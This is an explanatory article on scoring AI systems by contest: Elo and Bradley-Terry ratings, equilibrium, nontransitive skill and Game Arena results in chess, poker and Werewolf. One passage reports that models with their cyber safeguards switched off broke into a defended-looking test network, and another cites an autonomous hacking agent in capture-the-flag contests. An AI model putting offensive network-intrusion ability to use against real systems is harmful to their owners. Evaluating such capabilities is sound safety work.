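# Evaluating AI systems whose strength shows only in contests with other AIs

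## Abilities that exist only relative to an opponent

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do. In the most common kind, researchers give the system a fixed set of problems, such as exam questions or programming tasks, and count how many it solves. Because every system gets the same problems, two laboratories can run the test a year apart and compare the scores.

Some abilities do not fit this procedure. Nobody has a complete list of correct chess moves to grade a player against, and even with one, we could not predict how often the player wins, because a trap that catches a careless opponent may lose to a careful one. The same is true of poker, air combat, and breaking into a computer network while someone defends it. Researchers measure these abilities by making systems compete, so the result depends on the opponent.

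*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) sorts evaluations into "agent vs task" and "agent vs agent", where an agent is any system that acts. It points out that contests are sometimes the only option, because once a program has trained against copies of itself until it is far beyond human level, only other programs can test it. A newer reason for using contests is that the leading models now score close to the maximum on many standard tests, whereas a game gets harder as the opponents improve. Partly for this reason, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the platform described in *Game Arena*, on which language models play one another at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf.

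### When an opponent changes the task

An ability is opponent-dependent if its measured level changes with who the opponent is and what the opponent does. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, worked out a formal version. They treat skill among other agents as an average result over possible line-ups of those agents. For a contest between two, their formula comes down to

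score(X) = Σ w(o) · R(X, o)

where the sum runs over the possible opponents o, R(X, o) is X's average result against o, and w(o) is the weight that the evaluator puts on o. The weights are part of the definition. An evaluator who changes them gives X a different score, though X itself is the same as before.

A test can have rivals without measuring an ability that depends on the opponent. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate, identical mazes, scored so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, though neither can affect what happens in the other's maze. To identify such cases, they propose measuring how much replacing the other agents changes the tested agent's actions (action dependency) and its reward (reward dependency). The paired mazes have reward dependency but no action dependency. A program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors also has no action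 dependency, even though the game is a contest, so action dependency has to be averaged over many tested agents.

A cruder check settles most cases. An evaluator can take the record of everything one entrant did, replace its rivals, and see whether the record still makes sense. Exam answers still do, but chess moves do not, because each one responded to moves that the new opponent might never have made.

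Forecasting tournaments are mostly not contests in this sense, though they look like them. Entrants put probabilities on future events, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two ways the platform scores them. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, so a forecast of 80% on a yes-or-no question earns 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no. The Peer score is the average difference between the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome and the same figure for each other forecaster. Peer scores on a question therefore always sum to zero. As with the pair of mazes, a stronger field lowers a forecaster's Peer score without making the forecast any worse.

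Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. That margin is relative, but each team's score came from comparing its forecasts with what happened. Average scores therefore cannot form a cycle. If X has a higher average than Y on the same questions, and Y has a higher average than Z, then X has a higher average than Z.

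The prize can change this. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider two forecasters competing for one prize over one event, which one believes is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both are honest, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports a probability above 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. The problem is not only theoretical. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results, modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. His chance of winning depended on the other entrants, even though the accuracy of his forecasts did not. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a single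 winner always makes honesty strictly the best policy, and they propose a lottery in which better forecasts have a higher chance of winning.

In puzzle-style hacking contests, the difficulty of the puzzles does not depend on the other teams. The organisers hide short strings of text, called flags, in deliberately vulnerable programs, and teams score points by finding them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that a hacking agent called CAI collected 10,517 points in 64 minutes at one such event, which would take human teams more than 24 hours. The paper treats this format as solved for well-engineered agents and recommends contests in which teams attack and defend at once.

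A whole simulated company network, however hard to break into, is still a static target if no one is defending it, because it does not react to the system attacking it. One example is Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke through the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching. If a person or an AI were there to notice the intrusion and respond, the attacker's later steps would depend on how that defender reacted to the earlier ones.

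### What exactly is playing

A language model cannot play chess by itself. Other software has to describe the position to it, extract a move from its reply and handle replies that make no sense. This software is called the harness. The system under test is the model together with its harness, tools and compute budget.

The design of a harness can decide games. In the chess matches of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the model receives the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. It has no tools, so it cannot consult a chess engine. If it proposes an illegal move, the harness reports only that the move is invalid, and after four failed attempts at a single move the model loses the game. In a different test, *ChessArena* (2025), the model Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking produced a legal move 97.6% of the time when given a list of legal moves and 74.4% of the time without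 one. Under a rule that turns repeated illegal moves into defeats, the same model would be a considerably weaker player without the list.

The instructions given to models also affect what a contest measures. The poker prompt on the same platform as the chess matches tells models to maximise expected winnings, to start from theoretically sound play and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. The designers added this because a model might otherwise play to protect its chips or to entertain, and its results would then be a poor measure of its strength. The ability being measured also depends on whether models can see earlier hands. The designers let each model see the full history of a 100-hand episode, with both players' cards shown after every hand, so that it could learn how its opponent plays.

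In a contest, all of this applies to both systems. The opponent is also a model with a harness and a budget, so giving it more time to think can lower the tested system's score, just as giving the tested system less time can.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Suppose that three systems, A, B and C, play a game without draws. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. A payoff matrix sets this out, giving each system's expected result against every other:

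| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The diagonal is 50% because a system playing its own copy wins half the time. Skill in this example is nontransitive because A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Real results are less tidy, but Balduzzi and colleagues discuss the same kind of cycle among three Go programs.

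The game in the table is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. (If you subtract 50 from every entry, the two sides of each pairing add up to zero. For example, A gets +20 against B, and B gets −20 against A.) Chess is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no cut. In a general-sum game, the gains and losses don't have to cancel out. Two companies negotiating a contract can both profit from a deal or both get nothing, and a negotiator who always gets the larger share of the deals it makes may still do badly if it causes too many negotiations to fail.

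Game theory supplies a few more terms, and a small zero-sum game is enough to introduce them. An attacker picks one of two servers to break into, and a defender can watch only one. An attack on a watched server always fails. On the main server an unwatched attack always succeeds; on the backup, which has better locks, it succeeds half the time. The attacker's chances are:

| | Defender watches main | Defender watches backup |
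|---|---|---|
| Attack main | 0% | 100% |
| Attack backup | 50% | 0% |

A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. If the defender always watches the main server, the best response is to attack the backup, which works half the time. If the defender always watches the backup, the best response is to attack the main server, which works every time.

The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, which picks among the options at random with set probabilities. If the defender watches the main server two thirds of the time and the backup one third, an attack on the main server succeeds one time in three. An attack on the backup also succeeds one time in three, because the backup is unwatched two thirds of the time and an unwatched attack there works half the time. The attacker therefore gains nothing by favoring either target. Similarly, an attacker who goes for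 the main server one third of the time and the backup two thirds succeeds one time in three whatever the defender does.

These two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The attacker's one-in-three chance is the value of the game, the result when both sides play perfectly. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side can guarantee itself the value against any opponent, so the value is a natural standard for measuring players. General-sum games often lack such a standard because they can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

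The same reasoning applies when the strategies are whole systems. Suppose two players each choose one of A, B and C to send into a match. A player who always sends A will soon face C, which beats A. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, picking each system a third of the time, and each has a 50% chance of winning.

### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

"How good is A?" can mean at least three things, and the example answers each of them differently.

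A system's average win rate against a pool of opponents depends on the mix of opponents in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70% of games. A wins 50% of its games if it meets B and C equally often, 62% if four in five opponents are copies of B, and 38% if four in five are copies of C. A single rating fitted to an even round-robin, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, would rate all three systems equally and so predict even odds in pairings that are actually 70 to 30.

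Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found something similar in poker, where ten models current in February 2026 played 20,000 hands per pairing. Grok 4 finished third by chips won, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, and its total depended on large margins in the matchups that suited it. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player in the pool. GPT-5 mini lost heavily overall but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4's third place therefore depends on which models were in the pool. An average of this kind may still be enough for someone who knows which opponents a system will meet.

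An evaluator who expects an adversary to study the system before choosing an approach needs to know how badly A can be beaten. This requires A's result against its best response, the opponent that beats it most often, instead of its average result. Among the three systems, the best response to A is C, which holds A to 30%. A's exploitability is the 20-point gap between C's 70% and the 50% value of the game. B and C are equally exploitable, each by a different opponent. An equal mixture of all three has no such gap, even though each system in it is exploitable, because A, B and C each win only half their games against the mixture. With real systems, the hard part is finding the best response. A table of known opponents gives only the worst result so far, and a fourth system built specifically to beat A might hold it to 5%.

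The third possible evaluator is a developer who wants to know whether the system has improved. The usual test is to play the new version against the old one. Suppose the developer starts with A and replaces it with C, which wins 70% of their games. B then beats C by the same margin and replaces it, and A then beats B by the same margin. After three recorded improvements, the developer is back to the original system. Testing every version against one fixed opponent avoids this cycle, but the results depend on which opponent the developer chooses. Against B, the successive versions A, C, B and A win 70%, 30%, 50% and 70% of their games. Against A, they win 50%, 70%, 30% and 50%. The first upgrade, from A to C, therefore lowers the win rate by 40 percentage points if the fixed opponent is B and raises it by 20 if the opponent is A.

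## Ratings that give each system one number

A payoff matrix for 39 systems covers 741 pairings, which is more win rates than most people want to read. Leaderboard operators therefore usually reduce the matrix to one rating per system, fitted so that the difference between two systems' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Chess federations have ranked human players this way for decades. The method assumes that win rates combine in a particular way, which is closer to true in some games than in others.

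### From strength to win probability

The usual starting point is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each system i gets a positive strength γᵢ, and its chance of beating system j is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A system of strength 3 therefore beats a system of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths can differ by factors of thousands, so people usually report them on a logarithmic scale. The best-known is the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It sets R = 400 log₁₀ γ, which turns the formula into

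P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

If i is 400 points above j, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The odds are then ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies them by ten. A gap of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, 200 points 76%, and 800 points 99%. In games with draws, a draw usually counts as half a win.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, so a rating on its own means nothing until someone decides where zero is. In the chess ratings of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, zero is the rating of the weakest model in the pool, DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 189 points on that list and has 0 on a newer one from the same platform. DeepSeek V3.2 had left the pool, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 the weakest model in it, so the drop doesn't show that Claude Sonnet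 4.5 got worse at chess.

### Fitting ratings to results

Suppose two systems play 100 games and one wins 75. The odds are three to one, and 400 log₁₀ 3 is 191, so the best-fitting gap is 191 points. With many systems, a program looks for the strengths that make the whole set of results most likely. At the best fit, the following holds for every system i:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ · γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Here Wᵢ is the number of games i won, and Nᵢⱼ is the number i and j played against each other. The total wins the formula predicts for a system across all its games must equal the number it won. The program starts with equal strengths and adjusts them until this is true for every system.

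This condition applies only to totals. A system might win ten games more than predicted against one opponent and ten fewer against another, and its rating would be the same as if every prediction had been right. No finite strength fits the results of a system that wins every game, so programs usually add a tiny fraction of a fictitious draw between each pair of systems.

Elo's original procedure updates ratings after each game, without refitting them to earlier results. A player's rating changes by K × (result − predicted result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 20, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains about 2 points for winning and loses about 18 for losing. Updating after each game suits human players because their skill changes over the years. A released language model usually has fixed weights,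 so researchers tend to fit ratings to all the results at once.

Any fitted rating depends partly on luck, and the bootstrap is the standard way to measure how much. A program draws a new set of games at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings. It repeats this several hundred times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting ratings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in the chess matches with 1325 points and an interval from 1217 to 1428. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 1297 points and an interval from 1205 to 1405. The 28-point gap predicts that the leader would win 54% of games between the two, but these results are not enough to establish that it is the better player.

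Confirming a small rating gap takes many games. A 10-point gap means a win rate of 51.4%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 4,600 games if the two systems played only each other, without draws. Leaderboards for fixed tasks have the same problem. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It counted a difference between two entries only if the 95% interval excluded zero and the gap was at least two percentage points. Of the 45 pairs, 39 did not meet both conditions.

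A rating can also have a narrow interval when the formula is wrong. The bootstrap measures how much the ratings would vary if the same systems played a similar set of games again. It doesn't test whether the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry pattern.

### Transitive but not additive

Suppose A beats B in 55% of games, and B beats C in 52%. On the Elo scale, A is 35 points above B, and B is 14 points above C. A must then be 49 points above C, which predicts that A beats C in 57% of games. Adding rating gaps along a chain of opponents in this way is called additivity. It is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

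Games don't have to work this way. The true figure for A against C might be 90%, perhaps because A often plays an opening trap that B avoids and C falls for. Skill would still be transitive, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. But no three ratings can reproduce these win rates. If the three systems play one another equally often, the best fit predicts 67% for A against B, 64% for B against C, and 78% for A against C. The order is right, but each prediction is off by 12 percentage points. More games would narrow the confidence intervals without improving the predictions.

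The ratings can also put players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games in which this happens. Suppose, for example, that A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player in the ordinary sense, because it beats each of the others more often than not. But if each pair plays 100 games, A wins 110 and B wins 140, and the fitted ratings depend on these totals. B ends up about 77 points above A, and the ratings predict that B wins 61% of its games against A, when it really wins 45%.

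Their remedy is to give each player a second number. Besides a strength u, each player has a consistency v, and the logarithm of the odds that i beats j is

vᵢ · vⱼ · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones, while one with low consistency gets close to even results against everyone. In the example with 55%, 52% and 90%, giving A and C a consistency of 1 and B about 0.13 reproduces all three win rates exactly. If every player has the same consistency, the formula reduces to Elo.

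Bertrand and colleagues tested the idea by hiding a fifth of the entries in payoff matrices from many games and predicting them from the rest. On average across the games, their method predicted the hidden entries better than Elo did. The improvement was largest in games that people already considered cyclic, such as Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. On Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, extra parameters did not improve the predictions, and the paper does not explain why.

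They also analysed 4.7 million chess games between strong human players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million games from human tournaments of the strategy game StarCraft II. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than its evidence. The method classifies a game by the largest pattern in its payoff matrix, so smaller cycles could still exist, and human experts who learn from one another may have fewer odd weaknesses than programs do. The claim about additivity is better supported, because the counterexample is arithmetic.

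### What a single number buys

Ratings are still useful. After a new system plays a few opponents, its rating predicts its win rate against all the others, including those it hasn't played. A simple formula updates the rating after each game, and the result is easy to understand. Where skill is mostly transitive and roughly additive, the predictions are good enough for most purposes, such as choosing evenly matched opponents. Measuring the full payoff matrix requires running games between every pair of systems, which is expensive with language models.

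The clearest evidence on cost comes from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) by Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, who run the Game Arena platform. They compared 39 models across ten games: chess, checkers, Four in a Row (a version of Connect Four), Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex, a bargaining game, a word-association game and a coin-collecting game for teams. Playing every scheduled pairing the maximum number of times would have taken 384,200 matches and cost $3.81 million. Their scheduler needed only 147,015 matches, a saving of 61.7%, which reduced the cost to $1.44 million. The savings ranged from 50.5% in bargaining to 72.7% in Four in a Row.

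The scheduler works on one game at a time. Every few minutes it fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the results so far. For each pair of models that has already met, it takes the gap between their ratings, divides it by the uncertainty in that gap, and converts the answer into a confidence q that the model with the higher rating really is the better one. Up to q = 0.95, the pair keeps its full quota of matches. Above that, the scheduler keeps this fraction of the quota:

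1 − ((q − 0.95) / 0.05)³

With a quota of 100, a pair at q = 0.98 keeps 78 matches, a pair at 0.99 keeps 48, and a pair at 1 keeps none. This concentrates the matches on pairs whose order is in doubt. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their quotas, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%.

The headline figure is flawed because the scheduler mistakenly counted each match in the two team games as four separate results, which made its estimates look certain too early. The saving across the other eight games was 61.9%, almost the same as for all ten. If every scheduled pair in the team games had played its full quota, the overall saving would still have been 53.3%.

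Plomecka and colleagues tested whether the scheduler could save matches while preserving the ranking. They took an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played a complete round-robin of 6,120 games, and had the scheduler select games from the record. It used 1,462 on average. The resulting ranking agreed with the complete tournament on 98.9% of pairs, compared with 97.9% when they spread the same number of games evenly. The scheduler recovered the same top five in all 200 repetitions, compared with 54.5% for the even spread.

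The scheduler did no better than an even spread of matches in two respects. The root-mean-square difference between its ratings and those of the complete tournament was 36 points, compared with 34 for the even spread. It also ranked the wrong model first in 77.5% of repetitions, compared with 47%. This second problem is less serious than it sounds, because only 7 points separated the top two models in the complete tournament.

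The scheduler saves games by relying on ratings being additive. If A is well above B and B is well above C, its estimate for A against C soon becomes precise enough that it stops matching them. In the chess replay, pairs more than 400 points apart met only 2.4 times on average. That is reasonable if the formula holds. But if C had a trick that beat A three times in ten, two or three games would often fail to reveal it, and the fitted ratings would give no reason to schedule more.

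### Three games and three kinds of score

The Game Arena began in August 2025 with a knockout chess exhibition between eight models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced that the official ranking would come from matches between every pair, because a knockout depends too much on a few games. The three tournaments that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe follow that principle. Eleven models played chess, ten played poker and eight played Werewolf. These models were current in February 2026 and all now have stronger successors, so the tournaments are now mainly of interest for how the designers kept score.

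| Model | Chess (Elo scale) | Poker (big blinds won per 100 hands) | Werewolf (equilibrium rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
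| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour, and the ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit. Since the scale has no natural zero, the designers also had the models play the chess engine Stockfish at several skill settings with known approximate ratings on an established list of chess programs. These games allow a rough conversion to the list's scale, though it is less reliable for models stronger or weaker than all of the settings.

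A single rating suits chess well. When the models chose their own openings, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the designers ran a second tournament in which games started from 20 popular openings. Of the eleven models, only the two Gemini models then swapped places, and they were 10 points apart. Stockfish's assessments also suggest a general difference in skill, with the models about level in the opening and the stronger ones pulling ahead in the middle game. The weaker models attempted more illegal moves. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game, while the best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2.

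Even so, the largest gaps are only rough estimates. A lead of 1,325 points predicts that DeepSeek V3.2 would score about one point in 2,000 games against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The two played 40 games, which is enough to show that DeepSeek V3.2 is much weaker but too few to distinguish one win in 200 from one in 2,000. The exact size of the gap comes largely from adding up results against the models rated between them.

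The poker tournament used two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, and its designers had to control for much more luck. They dealt each sequence of 100 hands twice, with the players swapping seats and cards, so that both got the same good and bad hands. The 45 pairs played 900,000 hands in all. The score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.

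Here the ranking depends partly on whether models are scored by chips or by matches won. GPT-5.2 is first on both scores. It won the most chips and was the only model to beat all nine opponents, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches against each. Below it, the two scores give different orders, as the earlier examples of Grok 4's third place and GPT-5 mini's wins over Gemini 3 Pro Preview show. GPT-5 mini also won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, despite finishing last in chips by a wide margin.

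The models' playing styles may explain this. When it acted first, GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands. Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded to 44% of raises, more than any other model, and lost a small pot each time. Most of the other models fought back, and GPT-5 mini then lost big pots. Grok 4 was at the opposite extreme from Gemini, answering a raise with another raise 57% of the time, while no other model did so more than 36% of the time.

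One weak entrant can also have a large effect on the totals. Chips that one model loses go to another, so the six winners' net winnings equal the four losers' net losses, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of those losses. On average, playing GPT-5 mini added 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to each of the other nine models' results. That is more than the 9.5 that separate Grok 4 in third place from Claude Opus 4.5 in fourth. A chip count of this kind is a poor guide to which of two models will win their next match.

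**Werewolf** is a party game in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. The others try to identify them and vote to expel one player each day. Each night, one villager, the seer, can learn a player's role, and another, the doctor, can protect someone. The players win or lose as teams.

The designers decided against Elo as the main score because a model's win rate depends on the roles it is assigned. When one model played all eight seats, the villagers' side won 73% of games under the standard rules and still won 57% after rule changes. Roles also call for different skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for example, did worse than their rivals as the seer, who has to share secret information without attracting suspicion. The official rating therefore compares models role by role and gives more weight to the roles that best separate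 them, using a game-theoretic calculation that a later section explains.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared the Werewolf models pairwise over all 31,472 games and found no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Elo ranked the eight models in the same order as the official rating. Random samples of only 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, so a cycle in a small tournament may be just noise. Elo would have been enough to rank the models, but the more elaborate official rating separated the top models more clearly and showed which roles each model played badly.

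No single number covers all three games, though. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranks first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks near the bottom in chess, where GPT-5 mini's expected score against it, based on their ratings, is 84%, but it did far better than GPT-5 mini in poker and Werewolf.

### One rating for ten games

The newer Game Arena ranking combines games anyway. In the snapshot of 11 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356, GPT-6 Astra with 313 and GPT-5.5 with 284. The February models still on the list have fallen well behind, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview 23rd of 39, GPT-5.2 24th and o3 25th.

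Plomecka and colleagues produce this list by reducing every match in every game to a win, draw or loss and fitting one set of Bradley-Terry ratings to all of them. Each game gets the same total weight, however many matches it has. This puts chess and bargaining on a common scale but ignores how large a win was. A 100-hand poker match counts as one win whether the margin was one chip or thousands. Under this scoring, GPT-5 mini moves from last place at poker to 26th of 28, narrowly above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although the pool of opponents has also changed. The poker results stop in early October, so the top three models on the combined list have no poker score.

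As a rough ranking, the list is fairly robust. The researchers tried six other ways of combining the games, and each reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models. The same four models came top whichever game they left out. The order of neighbouring models is less certain, because only 11 of the 38 adjacent pairs were far enough apart to rule out chance.

The same data show that a rating depends on more than the model. Between the first release of the list, which had 23 models, and the November snapshot, eight models got an improved harness, and all eight rose in rating. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points. The other 15 entrants did not change, and the researchers held their average rating fixed to make the two lists comparable. None of the 15 moved more than one place relative to the rest of that group, but GPT-5.5, the leader of the first list, lost 27 points after 16 newer models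 had joined the pool.

The combined rating is much less reliable at predicting results in a particular game. Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, ranks last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players draw lines to complete squares. The overall ratings predict that it would win 60% of its matches against Claude Fable 5.2, but the separate ratings for Dots and Boxes predict that it would win fewer than 1%.

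Two models can also have nearly equal ratings despite being strong at different games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. In their matches at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Claude Opus 5 won 54, drew 1 and lost 13. GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches, and in bargaining it won eight games, lost two and drew twelve. A user who needs a negotiator or a planner would wrongly conclude from the combined ratings that the two models are interchangeable.

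When one number cannot fit all the results, a system's rating also depends on which matches are scheduled. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model from the pool and letting the scheduler test it again from scratch. The three top-ranked models were rated 61 to 71 points lower the second time. The drop remained when the researchers replaced the random results with their expected values, so luck did not cause it. The scheduler had cut short the lopsided matches, in which these models do best, and given the models mostly close ones, which pulled their ratings towards the middle of the pool.

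## Nontransitive skill: when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Skill in a pool of systems is nontransitive if some of them form a loop in which each beats the next more than half the time. A loop needs at least three systems. If no pairing is exactly even, any longer loop includes three systems that form a loop themselves, so an evaluator can detect loops by checking every set of three. Bertrand and colleagues call a game fully transitive if it has no loops and fully cyclic if a single loop passes through every player, and they argue that real games lie in between.

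### Patterns that resemble cycles

Nontransitivity is defined by true win rates, but a tournament only provides estimates of them. Suppose three equally good systems play an odd number of games in each pairing, without draws. Luck decides each of the three pairings, which gives eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so the systems appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten equally good systems contain 120 sets of three, so they produce 30 false cycles on average.

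Systems of unequal strength can also produce a cycle by chance. Suppose A beats B in 60% of games, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 69%, as additive ratings would predict. If each pair plays a best-of-three match, the results still form a cycle 19% of the time.

The most direct report of cycles among language models comes from *Who is a Better Player* (2025). Models played three full round-robins at five board games, including chess, tic-tac-toe and Gomoku, and the paper decided the winner of each pairing by best of three. With so few games per pairing, some cycles would probably have appeared even if the models' skill were perfectly transitive.

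Differences between games can also look like nontransitive skill. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models on 22 social games, such as bargaining, bluffing and Werewolf. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games. A model can be good at one game and bad at another while every game has a clear ranking, so this result isn't a cycle.

Pooling results from such games can create a cycle that exists in none of the games. For example, the order of strength might be A, B, C at chess, B, C, A at poker and C, A, B at bargaining. If the stronger player always wins, A beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Evaluators therefore have to look for cycles in one game at a time.

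A grader's preferences can also form a cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies language models that choose the better of two written answers. Such a judge may prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The answers don't react to one another, so the inconsistency lies in the judge's preferences and isn't evidence about skill in a contest.

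### What a rating does with a cycle

In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games. Ratings fitted to an even round-robin come out equal for all three systems, because the fit only has to match total wins and each system wins half its games. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate in every pairing. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, rock, paper and scissors would also get equal ratings, although paper beats rock every time.

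The ratings are equal only because every pair plays equally often. A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 points, so if A and C never meet, A ends up 147 points above B and 294 above C. The ratings then predict that A would beat C in 84% of games, when it would actually win 30%. If A and B are the pair that never meet, B comes first, C second and A last. Any of the three systems can be ranked first, depending on which pairing the schedule leaves out.

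Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove a general version of this. If the true win rates don't fit the additive pattern exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings, meaning the ratings at which the expected change from the next game is zero. Any fixed schedule that connects all the players has exactly one such set of ratings. The ratings will therefore settle, which may reassure an evaluator more than it should, since they partly reflect who played whom. Many platforms also choose opponents by current rating, so the schedule changes as the ratings do. Hamilton and colleagues think this explains why other researchers have found ratings that never converge under such matchmaking.

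### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most payoff matrices contain some ranking and some cyclic structure. Balduzzi and colleagues separate the two with the Hodge decomposition, which is simple for three systems.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and C beats A 59% of the time. The first step is to convert each win rate into the rating gap that would produce it, which gives 240, 120 and 60 points. The next is to average each row, counting the zero on the diagonal:

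| Gap in points | over A | over B | over C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +240 | −60 | +60 |
| B | −240 | 0 | +120 | −40 |
| C | +60 | −120 | 0 | −20 |

The row averages are the ratings, and the differences between them make up the transitive part of the matrix. By these ratings, A is 100 points above B, B is 20 below C, and C is 80 below A. The true gaps are 240 points in A's favor against B, 120 in B's favor against C, and 60 in C's favor against A. The ratings therefore leave 140 points unexplained in each pairing. The cyclic part consists of these 140-point advantages of A over B, B over C, and C over A.

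For n systems, write Gᵢⱼ for the gap between i and j. The decomposition is

Gᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + Zᵢⱼ

where rᵢ is the average of row i and

Zᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ (Gᵢⱼ + Gⱼₖ + Gₖᵢ)

Each term in the sum adds up the gaps around a loop, from i to j to k and back to i. Elo can reproduce all the win rates exactly if and only if the gaps around every loop add up to zero, as differences between ratings always do.

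The squares of the two parts also add up to the square of the whole, which provides a measure of how cyclic a matrix is. In this example the transitive part contributes 16,800 and the cyclic part 58,800, or 78% of the total. Ratings are correspondingly bad at describing it. They rank A above C and C above B, so they name the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. (A Bradley-Terry fit to an even round-robin gives slightly different ratings of 50, −31 and −19, because it matches total wins instead of averaging gaps. It names the same wrong favorites.)

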